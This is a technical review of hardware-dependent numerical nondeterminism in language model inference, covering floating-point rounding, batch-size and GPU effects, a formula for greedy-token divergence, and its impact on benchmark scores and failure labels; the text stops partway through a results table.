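# Hardware-dependent nondeterminism in language model outputs and its effect on failure labels and evaluation results

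## Why the same prompt can give different outputs

Numerical nondeterminism is variation in a language model's output caused by rounding and the order in which a processor adds numbers, not by deliberate random choice. It appears when the same model runs on the same prompt but with a different type of GPU (the processors that run most such models), a different number format, or a different number of other requests being processed alongside it. Often only a word changes at first, but if the model is an agent that edits files and runs commands, that word can lead it to run a different command and fail a task it would otherwise have finished. People who test models usually attribute such failures to the model alone.

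*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a small test of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. With random sampling off, the model completed the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at 1,000 tokens per completion (a token is a word or a piece of one). This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct. The rest of the 80 texts came from later differences within those two groups.

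### From logits to tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a logit, a score, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: a token with logit z_i gets probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A seed fixes the random draws, so that a second run with the same probabilities draws the same tokens. As T falls towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest logit. At "temperature 0" the software skips the draw and simply takes the token with the highest logit, which is greedy decoding. The seed then has nothing left to fix.

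Neither setting changes the logits. If the logits differ slightly between runs and the top two are close, the model can choose a different token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) includes an example from two greedy answers to the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%.

Once one token differs between two runs, the model is continuing two different texts, and they seldom match again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again in batches of varying size. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but for most requests almost no tokens matched between the first difference and the second.

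Outputs can also differ because the prompt itself has changed unnoticed. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) noticed that the standard prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. Test runs that went past midnight had up to 37.6% divergence between GPUs where there should have been none, until the researchers held the date constant.

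### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers store these numbers in floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the digits. FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 stored mantissa bits, while FP16 has 5 and 10. BF16 has 8 exponent bits, which give it about the same range as FP32, but only 7 stored mantissa bits. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are 1/128 apart in BF16, 1/1,024 apart in FP16, and about 0.0000001 apart in FP32. Both 16-bit formats therefore round 1.00012 to 1.

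BF16 is still popular because it takes half the memory of FP32 and overflows much less easily than FP16. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) had to discard every FP16 run of Gemma-3-4B because the model's internal values exceeded FP16's maximum of 65,504.

Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In a toy decimal format that keeps three significant digits, like the one Thinking Machines uses, 1230 + 23.4 is 1253.4, stored as 1250. Adding another 23.4 gives 1273.4, stored as 1270. Adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8, and 1230 + 46.8 is 1276.8, stored as 1280. Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c).

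The same thing happens in binary. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the small numbers first gives about 1.0078, while adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is too small to change the total. In FP32, the two orders give identical results. More mantissa bits make the discrepancies smaller but don't eliminate them. With 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last bits even in FP32.

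### How batch size changes a sum

Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Each number in the result is a dot product, which the GPU computes by multiplying thousands of pairs of numbers and adding up the products. The GPU program that performs a matrix multiplication, called a kernel, has to spread these additions over the GPU's hundred or so cores. Other people's requests can change how it spreads them, and this can affect the output of yours.

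1. The server gathers the requests that are waiting and runs them through the model together, which is much faster than taking them singly. The size of this batch goes up and down with traffic.
2. The requests become rows of one matrix. In the standard method the kernel cuts the output into tiles, say 128 by 128 numbers, and one core computes a whole tile, adding each dot product from start to finish.
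3. Fewer rows make fewer tiles. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 has only 64 of them, too few to keep the GPU busy. The software may then switch to a "split-K" kernel, which cuts each dot product into stretches, hands the stretches to different cores and adds up the partial sums at the end.
4. The additions now have a different grouping. Rounding falls in different places, and the last bits of the result change.

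For a small batch, a kernel may also use a different instruction for the tensor cores, the GPU units that multiply small blocks of matrices at once, and each instruction can add numbers internally in a different order. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores at all. Attention (the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens) and normalisation (which rescales its internal values) also contain long sums, and their kernels may split those too. The small differences pass from layer to layer until they reach the logits.

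The size of a batch can change the result for a request, but the content of the other requests does not. According to Gond and colleagues, the standard matrix and normalisation kernels give a row the same result at any position in a batch of fixed size. Most kernels lack batch invariance, meaning that their results can change with batch size, even though each row of a matrix product is mathematically independent of the others. Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two results differed by up to 1,669. The running totals in that calculation reach about a billion, so the error is a couple of parts in a million. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), part of the manual for the software library in which researchers write most models, warns that the first element of a batched product need not match the same product computed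 alone.

### Why another GPU gives other numbers

Changing the GPU can change the kernel as well as the grouping. Matrix libraries hold many kernels for the same operation and select one based on the shape of the matrices and the type of GPU. Some systems time the candidates on the machine and keep the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran one such search on three NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, L40S and H100), it selected the same configuration on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the selection for 1 shape in 9, because candidates with nearly equal speeds switched rank.

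Different GPUs can produce different bits even when they add numbers in the same order, because tensor cores don't follow the standard rules for floating-point rounding. They cut off low-order bits when they line numbers up for addition, and the width of the intermediate results differs between generations of NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA does not officially document this behavior, so researchers have had to infer it from tests. Nominal FP32 calculations may also be affected, because in a mode called TF32, tensor cores read only the first 10 bits of each input's mantissa. According to PyTorch, AMD's MI300 rounds down when it accumulates sums in this mode, while NVIDIA's hardware rounds to nearest. The GPU's ordinary cores have a multiply-and-add instruction that follows the standard and gives the same bits on every architecture, but it is far slower for large matrices.

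### Repeating a run, changing the batch, changing the GPU

People often run three quite different situations together under the word "nondeterminism".

Running the same batch again with the same software on the same GPU should normally produce identical matrix results. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Library* (2022), the manual for the company's matrix routines, guarantees bit-identical results on every run if the software version, GPU architecture and number of cores stay the same. Thinking Machines multiplied the same pair of BF16 matrices 1,000 times and got the same result every time. The guarantee does not hold when several streams of work run on the GPU at once under the default settings, or for a few routines if the user has chosen a faster, non-reproducible method.

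Sending the same request in a batch of a different size changes the shape of the matrix the kernel receives, so the guarantee of identical results at a fixed shape no longer applies. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore treats batch size as the factor that introduces nondeterminism on a single GPU. PyTorch's "deterministic" mode doesn't help here because, as Khatri points out, it removes noise between runs at a fixed shape but doesn't make kernels batch-invariant.

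Moving the request to another type of GPU removes the remaining guarantees. NVIDIA warns that the same function with the same inputs may not give identical bits on another architecture or with another number of threads. CUB, NVIDIA's library of basic GPU operations, lets programmers ask for sums that are identical from run to run on one GPU (the default) or identical on every GPU. The second option takes 20% to 30% longer on large inputs, and so far it covers only sums and similar reductions, not whole models.

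### The dispute over thread scheduling

Researchers agree that the order of additions varies, but they disagree about why. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to how a GPU schedules the thousands of threads it runs at once. In their formula for a parallel sum, the order of the terms is a permutation "determined by thread scheduling". If they are right, the same computation can give different results because a thread finishes earlier in one run than in another.

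Thinking Machines quotes a passage from that paper, without naming it, as an example of a common explanation that it says is "not entirely wrong" but misses the real cause. The order in which cores finish matters only if the kernel uses an "atomic add", an operation that lets many cores add into one memory location in whatever order they arrive. Some GPU programs use atomic adds, but the forward pass of a language model, the computation that leads from input tokens to logits, normally doesn't. Programmers avoid them by fixing the order of addition. To add 100 numbers, for example, five cores might each add 20, and a final step adds the five subtotals in a set order. The forward pass therefore gives bit-for-bit identical results when the batch is the same. But the batch size changes with the load on the server, and it determines how the numbers are grouped for addition. Users can't see the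 load, so the output looks random to them.

Most later work takes this side. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) calls the cause numerical and not stochastic, since a kernel's summation order depends on shape. Gond and colleagues also report that kernels in the forward pass don't use atomic reductions. But sources disagree about split-K. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) attributes its variation to thread scheduling, and Cooper and colleagues describe "classic" split-K as a race in which partial sums combine in order of arrival. NVIDIA, however, states that its own library adds the splits deterministically. These accounts are compatible if they describe different kernels, since split-K is a race with atomic adds but not with a fixed final step.

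The experiments by Yuan and colleagues don't settle whether races cause the differences. They compared 12 configurations that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and any of those changes can reorder a sum without a race. All 1,000 Feynman completions became identical once Thinking Machines swapped in batch-invariant kernels, but that isn't quite decisive either, because such kernels would have removed any atomic adds too. The repeated matrix product and NVIDIA's documented guarantee are better evidence. For a model on one GPU with standard kernels, the batch-size explanation looks right. It is less certain for several GPUs, because one common way of adding up partial results between them (a "ring" all-reduce) gives results that depend even on a request's position in the batch.

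An evaluator who wants to reproduce a run can record the batch size and GPU type and set them again, but has no practical way to do the same with the order in which threads finish.

### What it means for two runs to agree

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes text, which may include a tool call (a structured request to run a command, open a web page or edit a file). The program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. The full record of text, calls and results is a trajectory. At the end, a person or a test program gives the trajectory an outcome label of success or failure.

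Researchers use labelled trajectories to train and test detectors, which are classifiers that predict or flag failure or misbehaviour. Some detectors take the trajectory as input, and others, called probes, use the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it runs. Detectors are commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

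Two runs, or two sets of runs, can agree at five levels:

| Level | The runs agree if |
|---|---|
| Bits | every logit is identical down to the last bit |
| Tokens | the model emits the same tokens in the same order |
| Actions | the agent makes the same tool calls with the same arguments |
| Outcomes | each task gets the same label |
| Aggregate score | the overall figure, such as a success rate or an AUROC, is the same |

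Under greedy decoding, two runs whose computed values match bit for bit produce the same tokens and therefore the same actions. The outcome is usually the same too, though a web page may have changed between runs. But runs can also reach the same outcome through different actions, take the same actions after producing different tokens, or produce the same tokens from different values.

A model can generate the same tokens even when its activations differ. When Khatri changed the batch size in FP32, almost no activations at the generated tokens stayed bitwise identical, yet the tokens matched at every position he compared, for 5,610 texts per model. Different tokens can also lead to the same action, for example when an agent words its plan differently but runs the same command. But changing one token inside a file name results in a different call.

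Different tokens can still lead to the same outcome. Cooper and colleagues traced one flipped token in a school mathematics problem across three GPUs, and the final answer was the same on all of them. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of a technique for speeding up decoding, warns against treating a changed token sequence as a worse answer. So a high rate of token divergence doesn't by itself show how many labels are wrong.

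An aggregate score can stay the same even when individual labels change. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks on one GPU. On another, it fails five of those and solves five that it had failed before. Its success rate is still 60%, but ten labels have changed, and a detector trained on the second set learns from different examples of failure. Khatri found this kind of cancellation in probes, where changes in accuracy understated the number of changed decisions by a factor of two to nine. An average over many prompts can also hide changes that are concentrated in a few of them. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a kernel that agrees with its reference on more than 98% of prompts but changes the greedy token on more than 20% of the prompts in one subset, where the top two logits are close together.

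## Numerical analysis of when rounding error changes a token

Under greedy decoding, rounding can change a token only when the top two candidates have nearly equal scores. Cooper and colleagues used this to derive a formula for how often two GPUs will produce different text. The formula requires measuring the gap between the two scores and how much that gap changes from one GPU to the other.

### The margin and the shift

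The decision margin at position t is the gap between the best and second-best logits:

g(t) = ℓ₁(t) − ℓ₂(t)

The shift is the difference between that gap on GPU A and the same gap on GPU B:

Δ(t) = g_A(t) − g_B(t)

The token changes only if the shift is larger than the margin and goes against the leading token.

Cooper and colleagues give both quantities in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A token that leads another by x nats is e^x times as likely. A lead of 0.1 nats is a split of about 52.5% to 47.5% between two tokens, while a lead of 4 nats makes one token 55 times as likely as the other. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 0.125 nats in one run and trailed it very slightly in the other, so the shift was barely large enough to change the token.

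Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that the top-ranked token changes if and only if the logit of some other token gains more on it than the original gap between the two. That other token is usually the one ranked second, but it need not be. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) examined tokens that changed with batch size. For four of five language models, the alternative token was among the top two in 94% to 99% of cases. For the fifth, a DeepSeek reasoning model, the figure was 70%, and about a tenth of the alternatives ranked below the top 50. A formula based on the top two logits misses cases where the alternative is outside the top two.

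If the margin and the shift are unrelated, the probability that a given token changes is

p = ½ E[P(g < |Δ|)]

For each size of shift, one takes the fraction of positions with a smaller margin, and then averages over the shifts. The half is there because a shift is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it. If every token carries the same risk, the probability that two runs diverge somewhere in L tokens is

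1 − (1 − p)^L

### How close the ties are

Cooper and colleagues collected margins at 2.6 million positions from three language models. Most margins are large, with medians of 4 to 19 nats, but about 1% of positions lie within 0.1 nats of a tie, and roughly 1 in 10,000 lie within 0.001 nats. For x below 0.1 nats, the fraction of positions with a margin under x is approximately ρx, where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat.

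The shift was measured only up to the first differing token. In BF16 the median shift was 0.063 nats. LayerCast, which stores most weights in BF16 but computes in FP32, reduced the median to 0.000018 nats between the A100 and L40S, and to 0.000036 nats between either of them and the H100. Even with FP32 computation, only 4.0% of positions matched bit for bit between the A100 and L40S, and 2.3% against the H100.

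Tokens changed where the formula predicts they would. The median margin at the first differing token was 0.125 nats in BF16 and between 0.000011 and 0.000074 nats with FP32 computation.

The 0.125 figure comes from the number format. BF16 values are 0.125 apart between 16 and 32 and 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16, so many logits must be either equal or at least that far apart. *Vega-Fafnir* reports the same median for Qwen3-0.6B on a single RTX 4090, where the changes came from padding, batching and checking several tokens at once. All 296 first divergences had margins of 0.375 or less, and 39% of them were exact ties, compared with 1.5% of all positions. Close to zero, BF16 margins therefore follow steps more than a straight line, so a calculation that assumes a straight line will be rough there.

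### A worked example

Along the straight part of the tail, the formula reduces to half the slope times the average size of the shift. Take a slope of 0.1 and use the median shift in place of the average:

| Computation | Shift (nats) | p per token | Diverged by 300 tokens | Diverged by 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.063 | 0.00315 | 61% | nearly 100% |
| FP32, A100 and L40S | 0.000018 | 0.0000009 | 0.03% | 4% |
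| FP32, against the H100 | 0.000036 | 0.0000018 | 0.05% | 9% |

One token in 317 changes in BF16, and a worked answer to a school mathematics problem is about 300 tokens long. An agent on a long task can write 50,000 tokens, which makes divergence practically certain in BF16. With FP32 computation, divergence over that length is still uncommon but no longer negligible.

These percentages are approximate. They use the median shift, but the formula needs the average, which a few large shifts can pull well above the median. If the shifts followed a bell curve centred on zero, their average size would be about 18% above the median, and the 61% for BF16 would become 67%. The slope matters more, since the original BF16 figure ranges from 43% to 80% over the measured slopes of 0.06 to 0.17.

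### Why more precision never reaches zero

Because the tail is nearly straight, the number of exposed positions is roughly proportional to the shift. A shift ten times smaller changes about a tenth as many tokens, but near-ties still occur at arbitrarily small margins.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* compared Qwen2.5-0.5B's top token at 32,640 positions when it processed inputs alone and in a batch of 32 on the same GPU. Switching from FP16 to BF16 made the numerical shift between the two runs 8 times larger, as expected with three fewer mantissa bits. The number of changed tokens rose almost in proportion, about 7 times, from 45 to 320.

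No tokens changed in FP32, and the paper concludes that FP32 is a valid way to get deterministic output. The test is too small to show that. The spread of the shifts was about 870 times smaller in FP32 than in FP16. If the number of changed tokens falls in proportion, the 45 changes in FP16 correspond to an expected 0.05 in FP32, or one changed token in about twenty repetitions of the experiment.

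Cooper and colleagues did find one such case, even after replacing the matrix kernels with their own ReproFuse versions, which add in the same order on every GPU and should make these changes even rarer. A difference of about 0.00000006 still entered at the first attention layer on the H100 and grew as it passed through the model. At one position out of 381,426, the H100 computed an exact tie between two tokens, while the other GPUs had a margin of 0.0000038 nats. The software breaks ties by taking the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, so the H100 produced a different token from the other GPUs.

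### Measured divergence

Cooper and colleagues also compared the generated texts. They used greedy decoding at batch size 32 on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH500 (competition mathematics), AIME24 (30 harder competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). They ran each combination with three seeds on each GPU. The "across GPUs" columns below give the percentage of problems for which at least two of the three GPUs produced different tokens with the same seed. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons between seeds on one GPU in which the tokens differed.

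| Language model | Benchmark | Across GPUs, BF16 | Across GPUs, FP32 computation | One GPU, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | GSM8K | 88.9 | 0.15 | 19.1 |
| | MATH500 | 93.0 | 0.40 | 25.4 |
| | AIME24 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 100 | 0.51 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 66.6 | 0 | 17.3 |
| | MATH500 | 79.6 | 0 | 13.6 |
| | AIME24 | 86.7 | 0 | 17.8 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 30.8 | 0 | 12.1 |
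| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 70.8 | 0.23 | 6.0 |
| | MATH500 | 83.6 | 0 | 18.3 |
| | AIME24 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 99.5 | 0.51 | 20.1 |

In BF16, outputs diverged across the GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems. The divergence began an average of 65 to 208 tokens into the answer, depending on the model and benchmark.

The seed should not affect greedy decoding, so Cooper and colleagues attribute the divergence on one GPU to changes in how the server grouped requests into batches. They report divergence of 6% to 25%, but two of the AIME24 results are zero. The benchmark's 30 problems fit into a single batch of 32, which may be why the grouping never changed in those two cases. This doesn't explain the 17.8% divergence for Llama on the same benchmark.

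Outputs diverge less often on one GPU because the shift there is usually zero. Between seeds, 95% to 99% of BF16 margins were identical to the last bit. Changing the batch size has a larger effect. When Chu and colleagues compared requests in batches of various sizes with a batch-invariant reference, 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens changed at positions where the preceding text matched. The worked example's BF16 rate of 0.3% is at the bottom of that range. At 1.3%, a 300-token answer would diverge 98% of the time.

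### How well the formula predicts divergence

The worked example comes fairly close to the GSM8K results. It gives a divergence rate of 61% for BF16, compared with measured rates of 67%, 71% and 89% for the three language models. For FP32 computation it gives 0.03% to 0.05%, which is less than one of the benchmark's 1,319 problems, while the measured rates correspond to zero, two and three problems. One would expect the measured rates to be higher, because a problem counts as divergent if any pair of GPUs differs with any of three seeds.

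Cooper and colleagues tested the full formula, which uses the measured distributions instead of a single slope and a median, on the 18 combinations of language model, benchmark and method that showed any divergence. The median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5, so the formula tends to overestimate divergence.

That ratio is hard to reconcile with the rates in the table. A predicted probability can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can be at most 1.08 where 93% of problems diverged. Even if every BF16 combination had its highest possible ratio and the other six combinations had arbitrarily high ratios, the median would be only about 1.33. Perhaps the comparison used rates for single pairs of GPUs, which Cooper and colleagues describe as uniformly smaller than the rates per problem.

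The test is also weaker than one would expect from the number of combinations. Most of the BF16 rates are above 70%, and any formula with a high enough p will give values close to them. The rates near zero are a harder test, but each is based on only a few problems. The formula gets the scale right, from a fraction of a percent to nearly 100%, but there is no evidence yet that it can distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 80%.

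### Testing the independence assumptions

The formula assumes that the size of the shift is unrelated to the margin. *Beyond Reproducibility* supports this. Across 50 runs with different requests in the batch, logits varied by similar amounts whether a token's probability was near 0, near 1 or in between. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran TinyLlama in BF16 and FP16 on one GPU. The rounding error that built up inside the model was about as large whether or not the generated text changed. The median margin, however, was about 0.00001 where the texts diverged and 5.9 at matched positions in texts that agreed.

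*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* tested nine possible predictors of the shift's size and found that it depends somewhat on the model's confidence. The spread of shifts was about a quarter smaller where the model was most uncertain than where it was most confident. Shifts at near-ties are therefore slightly smaller than the formula assumes, which would make it predict too many changes. This evidence comes from changing the batch size on one small language model, so the pattern could be different for shifts caused by changing the GPU.

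Formulas that start from noise in each logit separately face a related objection. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, multiplied random matrices and compared single with batched results. A calculation that treated the errors as independent predicted that a different output would become the largest in 1.36% of BF16 trials, but this happened in none of 10,000. Yashwanth attributes the discrepancy to correlated errors, because the gap between two logits barely changes if they move together. Correlation can't be the full explanation, since it was weaker in BF16 than in FP16, yet the prediction was further off in BF16. The formula from Cooper and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses a direct measurement of the shift in the gap.

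The other assumption, that every token carries the same risk, holds reasonably well within an answer. In *Vega-Fafnir*, 32% of texts had diverged by token 64 when the model checked four guessed tokens at a time. A constant rate would give 54% by token 128, and the measured figure was 60% (95% interval 52% to 67.5%). A token's position did not help predict where rounding changed the choice (AUROC 0.45), whereas the margin predicted it almost perfectly (0.99). Chu and colleagues looked for a gradual build-up of error in the model's stored attention values before the first changed token and found none.

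The assumption fails between prompts. The same Vega-Fafnir experiment changed 41% of answers to GSM8K problems but 81% of answers to ARC-Easy, a set of simple multiple-choice science questions. The ARC-Easy answers had nearly twice as many near-ties. Using an average p for prompts that differ in this way makes the formula overestimate how many answers diverge. For example, if half the prompts have a p of 0.001 and half have 0.005, 52% will have diverged after 300 tokens, but the formula gives 59% with the average p of 0.003.

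Divergences are correlated across runs of the same prompt. In *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026), a model answered 300 prompts in FP16 under nine settings of a technique for faster decoding. Of the 2,700 texts, 161 differed from plain greedy decoding, but they split at only 47 distinct points. A given prompt typically split at the same place and to the same token under every setting. The formula gives the risk for one pair of serving configurations. Applying it again for each additional configuration, as if the risks were independent, would overstate how many prompts are affected.

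The shift may not carry over from one setup to another either. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B experiments, batching moved the margin at about 54% of positions in 256-token texts but at none in 512-token texts, apparently because the longer texts happened to get kernels that added in the same order. Measuring only 512-token texts would therefore give an estimate of zero for p.

### Changed text and changed answers

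The formula predicts changed text, not changed answers, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other.

Of the 192 multiple-choice answers whose text changed in *Vega-Fafnir*, only 2 had a different option letter. Du and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-3B wrote short programs in BF16 and FP16, only 26% of the texts were identical, but 97.6% of the programs had the same test result. In contrast, for TinyLlama on GSM8K, 41% of texts were identical and 58% of final answers agreed, so about 70% of the changed texts ended in a different answer. TinyLlama solved only about 2% of such problems in their tests, and a model's answers change easily when it is mostly guessing.

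Conclusions drawn from many answers can be even more stable. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced different tokens on two types of GPU in about 58% of calls. However, its accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, and all nine rechecked findings stayed the same.

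## Controlled experiments on GPU type, precision and batch size

Yuan and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on numerical nondeterminism, presented at NeurIPS 2025 as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They kept the models, prompts and greedy decoding the same and changed only the serving configuration. Accuracy varied by up to 9%, which is their most quoted result.

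### Twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 configurations, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran each configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32. Two of their four models were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These could use up to 32,768 tokens, and the other two up to 2,048. The benchmarks were AIME24, MATH500 and the easy, medium and hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks.

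This table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, in the order BF16 / FP16 / FP32:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 |
| MATH500 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 |
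| Coding, easy | 1.67 / 1.28 / 0.37 | 2.31 / 1.92 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.48 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.25 |
| Coding, medium | 2.28 / 2.21 / 0.44 | 2.08 / 1.84 / 0.78 | 1.44 / 0.24 / 0 | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.44 |
| Coding, hard | 1.19 / 1.98 / 0.42 | 2.15 / 1.90 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0 / 0 | 0.65 / 0 / 0 |

FP32 kept the spread below 0.8 points in every case. FP16 produced a smaller spread than BF16 for the ordinary models on every benchmark, but a larger one in 3 of the 10 reasoning cases.

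The texts varied much more than the scores. The ranges below cover the five benchmarks and the two models of each kind. For answer length, Yuan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation for each problem and averaged it over the benchmark.

| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with diverging text, reasoning models | 99.6–100% | 86–100% | 0–30% |
| Problems with diverging text, ordinary models | 53–100% | 16–73% | 0–17% |
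| Spread of answer length, reasoning models | 2,774–9,349 tokens | 2,090–8,027 tokens | 0–691 tokens |
| Spread of answer length, ordinary models | 8–211 tokens | 1–50 tokens | 0–3 tokens |

In reasoning models, FP16 mostly delayed the divergence. For the Qwen-based reasoning model on MATH500, outputs diverged after an average of 65 tokens in BF16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in FP32. An answer that diverges at token 395 and continues for thousands more tokens can still reach a different result.

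The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many of those MATH500 problems diverged. The main text reports over 90% in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32, but the appendix reports 99.6% and 5.8% for the same model and benchmark. Both sets of figures show far less divergence in FP32, but FP32 doesn't make long outputs deterministic. On the hard coding problems, 24% of the Qwen-based model's answers and 30% of the Llama-based model's still diverged in FP32.

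### The 9% figure

The 9% comes from one cell of the accuracy table, for the Qwen-based reasoning model on AIME24 in BF16. It is the standard deviation across configurations, not the gap between the best and the worst. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points and a standard deviation of 9.15 points equals fewer than three answers.

The best and worst scores differed by more than 9 points. On four L40S GPUs, the standard deviation over the three batch sizes was 13.5 points, so the highest and lowest scores must differ by at least seven problems, or 23 points. On the A100s, the model solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16, depending on the configuration, and 13 every time in FP32.

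On the larger benchmarks, the BF16 standard deviation was at most 2.3 points. Accuracy can differ by more than 9% between two AIME24 runs, but the difference should be far smaller than 9% on a benchmark with hundreds of problems.

### Variance under random sampling

Many evaluators sample several answers per problem at a temperature above zero and report the average success rate, called pass@1. Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding also adds variance to this average, and that people who use BF16 "may need substantially more runs" to reach the same confidence. They tested this at temperature 0.7 on A100s, with two GPU counts and three batch sizes, and calculated the standard deviation of pass@1 across the six configurations.

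They did not compare the result with the spread that sampling would produce by itself, but it is easy to estimate. If a model solves a problem with probability p, one attempt has a variance of p(1 − p). With n independent attempts at each of 30 problems, the standard deviation of the average is

√(mean of p(1 − p) / 30n)

A problem that the model solves half the time contributes 0.25 to the mean, and one that it always or never solves contributes nothing. Suppose the mean is 0.12 (an assumption, since the paper doesn't give success rates for individual problems). Sampling alone then gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points with 16 attempts and 0.8 with 64. The reported figures for the reasoning models on AIME24 are:

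| Language model | Attempts | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 1.72 | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 | 1.51 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.8 |

Sampling alone can explain these numbers. A standard deviation estimated from six values would normally fall between 0.4 and 1.6 times the true value, and all 12 figures do. Their average also halves, from 1.33 points at 16 attempts to 0.65 at 64, as expected when random variation is averaged over four times as many attempts. If some configurations made the model better or worse, more attempts would not shrink that part of the spread. A shift of a few tenths of a point could easily go undetected with only six configurations, but nothing in the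 AIME24 data suggests that BF16 needs substantially more runs.

The MATH500 results appear to support the claim better. With four attempts per problem, the spread was 0.32 to 0.60 points in BF16 and only 0.03 to 0.33 in FP32, and BF16 had the larger spread for all four models. The BF16 spread for Qwen2.5-7B can't be checked, because the appendix prints another model's scores in that row. The FP32 runs also do not seem to have been independent. Qwen2.5-7B in FP32 scored exactly 11.46% on AIME24 in all six configurations, which would be very unlikely unless the runs shared their seeds and drew the same tokens.

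With the same seeds, FP32 runs are nearly identical, while BF16 rounding soon makes each run a new sample. This makes a particular BF16 run hard to reproduce. But repeating the same output adds no information about the model's success rate, so the smaller spread across FP32 runs doesn't make an estimate of that rate more certain.

For a single attempt, the same formula gives 6.3 points. The reasoning models' greedy spreads on AIME24 in the two 16-bit formats were similar, at 9.15, 5.74, 4.60 and 6.00 points. Changing the configuration therefore has about the same effect on a long 16-bit answer as drawing a new random sample, which would explain why FP16 helped so little with the reasoning models' accuracy.

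Systematic differences between systems do persist under sampling. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran GSM8K under greedy decoding with six inference programs on L40 GPUs. Scores did not vary across repeated runs of the same program, but Llama 3.1 8B's score ranged from 73.3% to 84.8% depending on the program, and the gaps were nearly the same at temperature 0.7. Without one program, Ollama, Llama's range falls to 1.1 points. Different default settings or model files seem a more likely cause of an 11-point gap than rounding.

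### GPU type, GPU count and batch size

Yuan and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the three factors. Accuracy was too noisy, as they acknowledge, so they measured how much the probability of the top token varied before the texts split. They conclude that outputs are less stable on A100s than on L40S GPUs, with small batches than with large ones, and with four GPUs than with two. Their appendix has 40 comparisons for each claim (four models, five benchmarks, and both BF16 and FP16):

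| Claim | Comparisons that agree, out of 40 |
|---|---|
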